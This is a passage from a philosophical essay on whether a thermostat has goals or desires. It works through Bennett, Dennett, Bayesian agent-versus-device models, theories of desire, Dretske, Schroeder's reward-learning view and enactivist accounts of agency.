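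The controller only just passes. Bennett makes the condition a matter of degree. He readily accepts talk of wants when a goal unites thousands of mechanisms, rejects it when there is only one, and calls many cases in between "permissible but not very good". With three rules, the controller is near the bottom of this scale. It doesn't matter that people built it, because Bennett's condition concerns how complex a thing's behaviour is. The controller also doesn't need to be able to change its target of 20 °C, only its means of reaching it.

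A designer can strengthen the case for attributing a goal to a system. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. His hatred of Detroit and Chicago gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. Similarly, if an animal's food-getting mechanisms had come together by chance, seeing some of them at work would not help us predict others. Evolution and learning can remove the coincidence by preserving mechanisms because they get food, and a designer can remove it by including them for that purpose. Someone who knows why an engineer built the house controller, and has watched it deal with wind and sun, has some reason to expect that it will also respond to an open door. A thermostat's maker also had a purpose, but the thermostat has no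 further mechanisms to predict.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agreed that evolution or learning can support such predictions, but he doubted that the unity condition separates literal wants from figurative ones. In his view, one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", a tropism being an automatic response to a stimulus. The house controller's three rules would fit on a card, for example, and "it wants the house at 20 °C" is shorthand for those rules plus a guess about rules not yet seen. Dennett held that no system, human or otherwise, always responds appropriately, so systems can only approximate a creature with real goals, some better than others.

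Bennett also has a scale, but he thinks some things are too simple to be on it. To show that the thermostat is one of them, he needs a way to count mechanisms. He treats rules that differ only in a few numerical settings as one, so closing at 66 and opening at 70 count as a single rule. He has to judge simplicity by the rule rather than by physical parts, because he allows that two mechanisms may share most of their matter, and a single chip could run all three of the controller's rules.

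### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar comparison into a probability. They imagine an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of descriptions. A "device" description states which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the action that serves it best. The observer gives each family a starting probability of one half and divides that among its members. If M_d is the probability that the device family gives to the outputs actually seen, and M_g is the probability that the agent family gives to them, then by Bayes' rule

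P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Unlike Bennett, Orseau and colleagues do not automatically prefer the mechanical rule. In one of their examples, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, merely reacts to each position with a move. Describing the network mechanically would take a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The mechanical description is better for a falling stone, because wanting to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

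A test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A path straight to the magenta balloon favoured "agent" by over 900 to 1. Twenty-five steps in a circle favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1. The method also favoured "device" for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so none of the available agent descriptions could have fitted this behaviour well.

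The formulas in *Agents and Devices* are easy to apply to a thermostat, though the paper doesn't include that calculation. Suppose an observer sees a thermostat switch 20 times. The contacts close all ten times the coil is at its lower limit and open all ten times it is at its upper limit.

In the grid experiments, a device has a separate, unknown probability of each action in each context. The contacts close in the cold with probability p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten closings in a row is the average of p¹⁰ over that range, which is 1/11. The corresponding chance at the upper limit is also 1/11, and multiplying the two gives M_d = 1/121.

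An agent has one error rate for all 20 switchings, and again every value is equally likely beforehand. If the goal is to hold the temperature within the band, all 20 switchings are correct, which has a probability of 1/21. Let the observer also consider three other goals: the warmest possible room, the coldest possible room and the lowest fuel use. Each fits only half the switchings and contributes almost nothing. With a quarter of the weight on each goal, M_g is about 1/84, and

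P(agent) = (1/84) / (1/84 + 1/121) ≈ 0.59

If the observer thinks of four more goals that fit equally badly, M_g falls to about 1/168 and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.42. Considering more possible goals is therefore enough to change the observer's conclusion from "probably an agent" to "probably a device".

The choice of device descriptions also matters. With two contexts and two actions, there are only four fixed rules: always close, always open, close in the cold and open in the warm, or the reverse. If the observer considers only these, with one shared error rate, the correct rule gives 1/21. Its exact reverse also gives 1/21, because a rule that is always wrong predicts perfectly if the error rate is 1. M_d is then about 1/42. A goal of leaving the band as fast as possible would benefit in the same way if the observer considered it.

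| Goals the observer considers | M_g | P(agent) with separate probabilities in each context | P(agent) with four rules and one error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the band, plus three that fit badly | 1/84 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Hold the band, plus seven that fit badly | 1/168 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Hold the band, its reverse, and two that fit badly | 1/42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Collecting more data usually settles differences between observers who start with different assumptions, but it can't here because the switching rule and the goal of holding the band predict the same switchings. After 200 flawless switchings, the 0.59 in the first row would rise to 0.93, while the 0.33 beside it would not change. The rise would occur because the original device family has two unknown probabilities to fit and the agent family has only one. The penalty for the extra unknown grows with the number of observations,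 regardless of whether the thermostat wants anything.

Orseau and colleagues call the probability that a system is an agent subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also warn that everything might look like an agent if descriptions are weighted in a way that penalises long computations, and they suggest giving goals less weight to compensate. That correction makes sense only if the observer already believes that some things are not agents.

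### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, judge a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, as Dennett does, but they compare it with random choice rather than a mechanical rule. To score a system against a given goal, they consider every level of success the system could have, from worst to best, and find the most random behaviour that would achieve each level. They then take the one that best predicts what the system does and calculate how much better it predicts than random choice would.

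One example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat's task has the same structure as the mouse's. The coil is at its lower or upper limit, just as the cheese is on the left or right, and the contacts close or open, just as the mouse goes left or right. A working thermostat always switches in the direction that brings the room back towards the set point, so it scores 0.69 per switching, the same as the perfect mouse. This can't answer Bennett's objection that a switching rule predicts the thermostat as well as a goal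 does, because the score doesn't measure how well such a rule would do.

If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat's score for controlling the room's temperature drops to zero, because on this measure a system can't be directed at an outcome it can't affect. That seems right, but it is odder that a thermostat that heated a room only when the room was already warm would also score 0.69, because its failure would be as predictable as a working thermostat's success. MacDermott and colleagues note that such systems could get a negative score instead.

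The result also depends on which outcome we record. If we record only whether the room warms or cools after each switching, the working thermostat scores zero, because it causes both equally often and neither a liking for warming nor a liking for cooling predicts what it does. If we record whether the room moves towards or away from 20 °C, the same thermostat gets the maximum score. A thermostat stuck on, tested equally often in cold and warm rooms, would get the opposite results. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the score measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that a system lacks a goal.

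### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has any of these features requires a further choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

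We could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the furnace. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. Its response to cold is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if we think of it as following a rule that always gives the same response to the same temperature. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 °C could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. On their view, then, whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the frame.

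Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and say it is unclear how anyone should choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is more than their examples show. Needing a standard to answer a question doesn't make every standard equally good. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat calls for more heat, while the broken one sends the same signal as before. If we require a goal to help predict how a system's output will change when someone interferes with it, we have a reason to dismiss the broken thermostat's supposed goal. But this requirement doesn't settle whether to prefer the working thermostat's goal to its switching rule, since both predict the same response to the window.

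### Whether usefulness can settle what the thermostat has

The 0.59 in the calculation above measures how well one description of the thermostat does for an observer with particular assumptions. It differs from the probability that the thermostat contains a mercury switch, which observers could check by opening the case. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device, so the two descriptions are not rival guesses about what is inside. For AlphaGo or a falling stone, the difference between the descriptions may be so large that no sensible change of assumptions would reverse it, but for the thermostat a longer list of goals is enough.

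Bennett's test depends less on the observer. The philosopher Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its wants when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the test is whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. On this view, a thermostat would have no wants even if nobody had ever opened one.

Even if a goal adds nothing to our explanation of the thermostat, the thermostat may still have one, because a superfluous statement can be true. Bennett tries to rule this out by arguing that the concept of desire is essentially explanatory, so it doesn't apply where it explains nothing. But the thermostat's goal does explain its switching, only no better than the switching rule does. To reject the goal, Bennett therefore needs a principle that favours the simpler attribution when both explain equally well. He appeals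 to Lloyd Morgan's Canon, a rule for interpreting animals that favours the hypothesis requiring lower mental capacities, and he says that he is assuming it and not defending it. The canon is sensible advice about what to believe when the evidence is equal, but it doesn't show that the higher hypothesis is false.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the unity condition would rule out real intentions in a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that the creature could still meet the condition, since it might respond to many different cues. If it made one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he saw no strong intuition that it was pursuing a goal. That may be true if we know nothing else about the creature. But if we learned that it felt hungry and that eating relieved the feeling, many people would say that it wanted the fly, however simple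 the link between stimulus and movement.

Bennett treats the unity condition as necessary but not sufficient for wanting. He suggests that a thing with wants may also need the right kind of internal process linking input to output, or states that change how it will respond to later inputs. So the house controller could meet the unity condition without wanting anything.

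## What theories of desire imply about a set point

Bennett thought that meeting the unity condition might not be enough for wanting, but he only hinted at what else it takes. Other philosophers have proposed theories of desire, and most of these theories supply a condition we can use to ask whether a thermostat with its lever at 20 °C wants the room to be at 20 °C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, she likes the thought of tea and dislikes being without it, her mind keeps returning to it, and it seems to her a good idea. Theories of desire differ mainly over which of these tendencies is essential, and a thermostat has at most the first, the tendency to act.

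### Consistent choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without assuming anything about what goes on in their minds. In the revealed preference theory that grew out of this, someone prefers X to Y if they choose X when they could have had Y, and never choose Y when they could have had X. In the strongest version of the theory, consistent choice is all there is to having a preference, not merely evidence of one.

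Whether the thermostat chooses consistently depends on how we describe its options. If the options are closing or opening its contacts, it closes them in a cold room and opens them in a warm one, so it has no stable preference. If the options are moving the room towards 20 °C or away from it, a working thermostat always chooses the first when the temperature is outside its one-degree band.

If we describe the options as temperatures, we can work out how the thermostat ranks them. At 14 °C, closing the contacts will take the room to 15 °C, and opening them will let it fall to 13 °C. The thermostat closes them, which reveals a preference for 15 over 13. At 12 °C it also reveals a preference for 13 over 11, so if its preferences are transitive, it prefers 15 to 11, even though the switch is in the same position at both temperatures. Above the band, cooler rooms rank higher. But the thermostat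 never has to choose between 15 °C and 25 °C, so its behavior doesn't reveal whether it prefers a room five degrees too cold or one five degrees too hot.

It is doubtful that any of this is choice. In the formal theory, a choice rule is a function that takes a set of available options and returns one or more of them. The thermostat's behaviour fits such a function, but so does that of a marble in a bowl, which always settles at the bottom rather than on the rim. A defender of the theory could exclude both by requiring a chooser to be aware of its options and to pick one based on its beliefs and desires, but that would bring back the mental states that Samuelson's approach was supposed to avoid.

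The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that the theory fails even for people, because what someone chooses depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Romeo takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he would rather die than live with her. The thermostat raises the same problem when a lamp warms its coil and the heater stays off in a cold room. Judging by its choices alone, we would have to say that it prefers a cold room whenever the lamp is lit. To say instead that it preferred a warm room and made a mistake, we would also have to attribute a belief to it.

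### Dispositions to act

The most widely held theories treat desire as a disposition to act. In the simplest version, to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring p about. The thermostat meets this condition, but the condition is too loose even for people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter.

A more careful version requires a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. Someone who wants a mango will look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. None of the three beliefs that McCarthy attributes to the thermostat is about what closing the contacts will do. We could add one, but it would be a strange belief, because the thermostat wouldn't lose it or do anything different however often closing the contacts failed to warm the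 room.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions. This account handles a case from Dennis Stampe, in which a nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make her double fault and, because of that belief, serves that way. Her belief is not a desire to double fault, because producing the double fault is not its function. The function of the thermostat's lever is to make the device hold the chosen temperature. Whether the lever counts as a desire depends on whether a function can come from a designer as well as from natural selection, the source Millikan and Papineau mainly have in mind.

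### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the purchases don't match, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. Philosophers use this to contrast desires, which the world is supposed to fit, with beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world. Many wall thermostats have a part corresponding to each. If the thermometer on the cover reads 20 °C in a room at 15 °C, the reading is wrong, but if the lever is set to 20 °C, the room needs to change.

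In his 1987 paper "The Humean Theory of Motivation", Michael Smith restated the metaphor of direction of fit as a claim about causes. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the subject perceives that not p, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the subject to bring p about.

When a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room cools to 18 °C, the coil bends, the lever stays where it was, and the contacts close and turn on the heat. The set point persists despite evidence that the room is not at 20 °C, and it disposes the device to bring the room back to that temperature. The coil's earlier shape, which corresponded to a room at 20 °C, does not persist. The thermostat thus has one state that behaves like a desire and another that behaves roughly like a belief, although the perception that is supposed to displace the "belief" is not a separate state.

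Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found that some human beliefs and desires don't fit Smith's account. Smith's 1994 restatement refers to a perception "with the content that not p". Sobel and Copp think Smith chose this wording because to perceive that the road is wet is already to believe it, so the original wording would use belief to explain belief. But people can dismiss a perception that merely has such content. An experienced driver who seems to see puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Desires can also fail to endure. Sobel and Copp imagine Sue, a fair-weather fan of the 49ers, an American football team, who stops wanting them to win when she sees them losing.

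The thermostat has no such exceptions, so it fits Smith's description better than some of the people he meant it to cover. It always responds to what the coil registers, and its response doesn't weaken after a run of cold nights.

Smith could reply that he was only sorting the states of creatures that already have minds. In his 1992 paper "Direction of Fit", Lloyd Humberstone took it as clear that nobody was offering an analysis of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith presents his formulation as an account of what a desire is. If Humberstone is right, Smith's formulation does not imply that thermostats have desires, but we also can't use it to determine which things do.

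Humberstone's own proposal depends on intentions about one's own states. Someone who believes p has a background intention not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires p intends that p be so, given that they desire it. This excludes the thermostat, which has no such intentions, and also seems to exclude rats and infants.

In *Changing direction on direction of fit*, Gregory (2012) argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's, and that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms. One such proposal is that beliefs ought to conform to the world, while the world ought to conform to our desires. When the lever is at 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C, it seems that the room ought to be warmer. But if the occupants have gone away for a month and forgotten to turn the heating down, the lever ought to change instead. The "ought" depends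 on what the occupants want, so it gives us no reason to attribute a desire to the thermostat.

### Why learning matters to Dretske

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) aims to explain how a state, such as a belief, can affect behaviour through its meaning. By contrast, when a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, the meaning of her words has no effect on the glass.

Dretske starts with indication. One state indicates another if it would not occur unless the other did, as smoke indicates fire. A state represents something if its function is to indicate it. On this account, the thermostat's bimetallic strip represents the temperature, because it indicates the temperature and the designer gave it that function. For belief, Dretske also requires that the state control behaviour because of what it indicates. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates this with a rat in a box where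 pressing a bar delivers food only while a light is on. The rat has an internal state that indicates the light, and training connects this state to pressing the bar, because pressing works when the light is on. The state then controls the rat's behaviour because it indicates the light, which makes it a belief or something close to one.

Dretske likened a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to a duke who stands up when the queen enters. In each case, an internal state represents a change in the surroundings and sets off a response. The essay *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the word "because" hides a difference between the two cases. In Dutch, the conjunction "doordat" fits the thermostat, while "aangezien" fits the duke because it suggests someone who considers what to do. This shows that Dutch speakers distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't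 show that they are right to do so.

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes of behaviour from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with the thermostat in his house, which turns the heater on when the temperature falls below 68 °F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever someone did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than, say, the washing machine. Dretske thinks that when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we cite a structuring cause.

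The designer also chose the strip because of what it indicates, so it is not obvious why the thermostat fails. The best answer is that the strip is connected to the contacts because the designer believes that strips of this type bend with the temperature, not because of what this particular strip indicates. A factory will connect a defective strip just as readily as a good one. In the rat, the connection would not have formed if that rat's own internal state had not correlated with the light.

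Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds it unsatisfying to reply that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, along with plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He suggests it may help to say that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew, but he thinks the learning requirement needs more defence than that.

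Butlin also thinks that learning is not enough. AlexNet, a program for labelling images, learned to respond selectively to pictures of pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its outputs have no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be able to produce outputs because they contribute to success over a series of interactions. The thermostat does affect what its sensor registers next when it closes its contacts, but it never learned to close them.

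Ludwig rejects the appeal to history. He argues that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their actions by their reasons, although they had no past in which to learn anything. He also points out that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its content by coming to control behaviour, so that content can't explain how the state gained control. It gained control because of what it used to indicate. If Ludwig is right, representing the light does no more to explain the rat's pressing than representing the cold does to explain the thermostat's switching.

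### The lamp under the sensor

Anything that can represent can also misrepresent. A person can believe there is a fire when there isn't one, whereas smoke can't indicate a fire that isn't there. Suppose the room is at 14 °C, but a nearby lamp keeps the thermostat's coil at 21 °C, so the heater stays off. Has the coil misrepresented the room's temperature?

On Dretske's account, whether the coil is in error depends on its function. It is in error if its function is to indicate the temperature of the room, but correct if its function is to indicate its own temperature. The designer wanted the device to heat rooms, so the first answer seems better, but the error then depends on someone's purpose. A reptile keeper could mount the same thermostat in a tank to hold the spot under a lamp at 20 °C. A coil at 21 °C would then make no error, although its physical state would be exactly the same as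 in the room.

Even the designer's purpose doesn't fully settle what the coil represents. If the thermostat has an anticipator that warms the coil, either the coil misrepresents the room's temperature every time the heater comes on, or its function is not quite to indicate the room's present temperature.

Stich finds similar problems in animals, where there is no designer to consult. The trained rat's internal state indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. What a state indicates can also be unclear. Some birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, but can't tell them from viceroys, which look similar. The bird's internal state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch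 or viceroy" where viceroys are common. Stich thinks there is no principled answer for the cases in between.

A thermostat's coil can also misrepresent the temperature of a house, as when someone lights a lamp beneath it, so misrepresentation doesn't neatly separate the rat from the thermostat. The thermostat's errors may even be easier to identify, because we can look up its function in the manual. The difference is that the thermostat's function comes from someone else's plans, while the rat's comes from its own training.

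### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor argued that the mind works through internal representations. Critics asked how to decide which things have them, since a theorist who may explain any response by a representation could say that even a paper clip has them.

Fodor answered in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). Paramecia are single-celled organisms that respond to simple features of the water around them, such as its warmth. Fodor called such properties nomic, meaning that they figure in laws of nature. People can also respond selectively to non-nomic properties, such as being a crumpled shirt. No law of physics connects crumpled shirts as such with anything in the nervous system, so Fodor thought that a creature must represent them as crumpled shirts to pick them out.

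The thermostat falls on the same side of this line as the paramecium, because a law connects the temperature of its metal coil with the coil's curvature. So on Fodor's test the coil represents nothing, whereas Dretske allows that it represents the temperature. The lamp poses no puzzle for Fodor, because a coil that represents nothing can't misrepresent the room. Dennett's enriched thermostat would probably pass the test, since laws don't involve properties like being a huddled, shivering occupant.

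*Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989) finds Fodor's arguments provocative but claims that counterexamples make them inconclusive. One difficulty is that people respond to a crumpled shirt only through the light it reflects, and light does obey laws. If such laws can explain each step of the response, it is unclear when we need to mention a representation. Fodor's answer also largely leaves out desire. It might explain which things can represent a room at 20 °C, but it doesn't explain what it takes to want a room at that temperature.

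### Desire as reward-based learning

Dretske also connected desire with learning. The rat came to connect seeing the light with pressing the bar because pressing produced food. Dretske identified the rat's basic desire for food with its tendency to form connections that lead to food. Timothy Schroeder developed the idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his view, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, defends the theory again, holding that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward in this learning sense.

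A heating controller that learns would show what is missing from the thermostat. Butlin describes a common learning method in which the system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from taking a certain action in a certain state. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state.

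Suppose heating takes a room from 18 °C to 19 °C and then to 20 °C, where the controller gets a reward of 1 and the trial ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, both estimates start at zero, and the controller corrects half the error each time.

| After trial | Estimate for heating at 18 °C | Estimate for heating at 19 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Heating at 18 °C never brings a reward directly, but its estimate rises because it leads to 19 °C, where a reward is one step away. If someone disconnected the furnace, the rewards would stop and both estimates would fall. An ordinary thermostat has nothing like these estimates, and the results of closing its contacts never make it more or less likely to close them again.

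The thermostat therefore has no desires on Schroeder's theory. The learning controller, which engineers could build from a few cheap parts, may well have a desire if its sensor reading counts as a representation of 20 °C. Its target stays at 20 °C and only its estimates change, so the theory doesn't require a target that can change.

Schroeder has independent reasons for a theory that excludes thermostats. He treats desire as a natural kind, something whose real nature science can discover, and looks for the common cause of its familiar effects on action, feeling and thought. He finds it in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified activity in this system with pleasure, and desires with episodes of pleasure. Schroeder holds that the system causes pleasure but is not identical with it. Some evidence favours his view, since certain drugs produce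 pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats without a working one can still enjoy tastes.

A drawback of the theory is that it separates desire from most of what people associate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under this theory, a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about them, as long as it could represent and learn in the right way. The theory also has an awkward consequence for a person who can no longer learn.

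### Pleasure, value and attention

According to pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson, who defends a view of this kind, imagines creatures that can't act but would be pleased by some things and displeased by others, and he thinks they would have desires. A thermostat is the reverse case, since it acts but presumably feels nothing. Critics reply that pleasure is typically an effect of getting what one wants, so it can't be what wanting consists in.

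On value-based theories, something desires p only if it believes that p is good, or p at least appears good to it. Warren Quinn argued for a link between desire and value by imagining a man who resembles a thermostat. The man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds off, but not to hear music or for any other purpose. Quinn thought that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good in doing so. Smith is willing to call the man's urge a desire. Quinn's point about reasons seems right, but it doesn't follow that the man has no desire, since people can have pointless desires. Value-based theories also have trouble with animals. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it is hard to believe that the rat represents anything as good.

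T. M. Scanlon proposed that someone desires something, in one sense, if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light and their attention keeps turning to considerations in its favour. A thermostat has no attention, so it doesn't meet this condition. But Scanlon offered the condition only as sufficient for desire, so failing to meet it doesn't show that the thermostat lacks desires. To conclude that, we would also have to claim that nothing has a desire without this kind of attention.

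Some philosophers define a desire as a state with enough of the typical features of desire, rather than one essential feature. The thermostat has a tendency to act but hardly any of the other features usually listed, so this definition excludes it. These philosophers rarely say how many features are enough, so the boundary remains unsettled.

### Which theories need a further clause

A theory of desire excludes the thermostat if the thermostat lacks the feature that the theory takes to be the essence of desire. Otherwise, the theory can exclude it only by adding a further condition.

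| Theory | Does the central idea exclude the thermostat? | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | No | Choosing must involve awareness of options |
| Disposition to act | No | The action must depend on beliefs about means |
| Smith's direction of fit | No | The state must belong to something with a mind |
| Humberstone's direction of fit | Yes | Intentions about one's own beliefs and desires |
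| Fodor on representation | No | A response to properties that figure in no law |
| Dretske | Disputed | The system must have learned its response |
| Schroeder | Yes | Reward-based learning |
| Pleasure-based | Yes | Feeling |
| Value-based | Yes | Seeing something as good |
| Attention-based, if complete | Yes | Attention to reasons |

Fodor's central idea is that minds contain representations, and he added the test about laws in reply to the worry about paper clips. It is less clear whether Dretske's requirement of learning is also an addition. If his central idea is that a state controls behaviour because of what it indicates, the thermostat seems to qualify, since the designer chose the strip because it indicates temperature. But if the state must control behaviour because of what it has itself indicated in the past, then learning is part of the central idea. Dennett asks why anyone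 should accept this second version.

Theories that define desire by the behaviour it produces tend to need a further condition to exclude the thermostat, because a thermostat produces the right behaviour. Whether adding such a condition is legitimate depends on the reasons for it. But a theory that doesn't need one isn't necessarily better. Humberstone's theory excludes the thermostat without an added condition, but it seems to exclude the rat as well.

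## The view that only self-maintaining things have goals of their own

If a thermostat fails to keep a room at 20 °C, the occupants get cold but the thermostat is unharmed. An animal that fails to find food starves. The philosopher Hans Jonas and his successors hold that this difference is why the animal has goals of its own and the thermostat does not. They focus on what the owner of a state stands to lose, whereas most theories of desire focus on what the state makes its owner do, feel or learn.

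### Jonas's critique of cybernetics

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), Jonas objected that cyberneticists confuse serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, serves the purpose of the people who fire it and has none of its own. A feedback machine has a part that senses, a part that acts and a connection between them. An animal has these too, but Jonas thought that in an animal the connection is need.

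The need comes from metabolism. An organism constantly breaks down and rebuilds its own material, so it exists only as long as it keeps working, while a machine exists whether or not it is running. A thermostat left in a drawer for ten years will probably still work, but a mouse would die there within days.

This view draws on an older distinction between extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user, and intrinsic purpose, which Aristotle and Kant attributed to organisms. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, defends the distinction against the cyberneticists and the biologists they influenced. In his view, a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. An artefact has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so comparing organisms with artefacts can't explain what it is to have a goal.

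Jonas argues that the thermostat's target comes from someone else and that nothing is at stake for the thermostat. The first claim alone does little to show that the thermostat has no goal of its own. A watchman hired to keep a greenhouse warm gets his goal from his employer, but while he works it is his goal too. Similarly, a mouse doesn't choose its hunger, but finding food is still its own goal. So the argument depends mostly on the second claim.

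Some organisms seem to be exceptions to Jonas's claim that an organism exists only while it keeps working. A dried-out tardigrade, a microscopic animal that lives in moss, can survive for years with no detectable metabolism and revive when it gets wet. While dry, it resembles the thermostat in the drawer. Jonas could answer that a dried tardigrade has no goals until it revives, which isn't implausible, but he would then have to give up his claim about when an organism exists.

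It is also unclear how much Jonas means by "need". He thought that an organism is concerned about its own existence, and that people recognise this concern in other organisms because they are alive themselves. In "Naturalized Teleology" (2023), Carl Sachs agreed with Jonas that cybernetics fails to explain purpose, but concluded that recent work on how organisms are organised does explain it, without Jonas's appeal to what being alive is like. Sachs therefore advised enactivists, who try to explain minds through the self-maintaining activity of living things, to leave that appeal out of their science. He left open whether they need it in a broader philosophy of nature.

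### Being alive and doing well

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had already described how living things are organised without referring to concern. They called a system autopoietic if its processes produce the components, including a boundary, that make those processes possible. For example, a cell's reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. In 2002 Varela and Andreas Weber combined this idea with Jonas's to argue that organisms have real purposes.

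Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, saw a gap in that argument. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps producing itself or disintegrates. Autopoiesis might therefore explain why death is bad for a bacterium, but not why a weak sugar solution is worse for it than a strong one when it can survive in both.

Di Paolo added a condition, adaptivity, to fill the gap. Any such system can survive only within a certain range of states. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, distinguish changes that move it closer to the edge of that range from changes that move it away. When it is near the edge and getting closer, it acts on that difference and stops before reaching the edge. A thick-walled cell that merely withstands a shock is robust but not adaptive.

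The thermostat does something very similar at 19.5 °C, when it turns a falling temperature into a rising one. But 19.5 °C is the edge of a range someone chose for the room. A temperature of 10 °C wouldn't destroy the thermostat, so this d doesn't measure its distance from anything that would.

Even with adaptivity, explaining ordinary success and failure in terms of survival takes further argument. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) identifies two problems: how to define the range of survivable states so that a system can do badly and recover, and how the processes that set a norm relate to those that follow it. Its model is a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism for swimming up chemical gradients. The metabolism determines which conditions are good for the system, and the swimming helps it reach them. In a thermostat, by contrast, the coil and contacts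 follow a norm that a person sets with the lever.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the best-known definition in this tradition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They argue that an agent must define itself as an individual (individuality), be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate this activity by norms that arise from its own organisation (normativity).

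The thermostat fails the individuality condition because an observer has to decide whether its boundary includes the furnace. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to mark it off, each observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell needs no observer because it builds its own boundary. However, the regress argument shows only that some individuals must define themselves, not that everything with a goal must do so.

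Interactional asymmetry is harder to assess. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its environment and Q for the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

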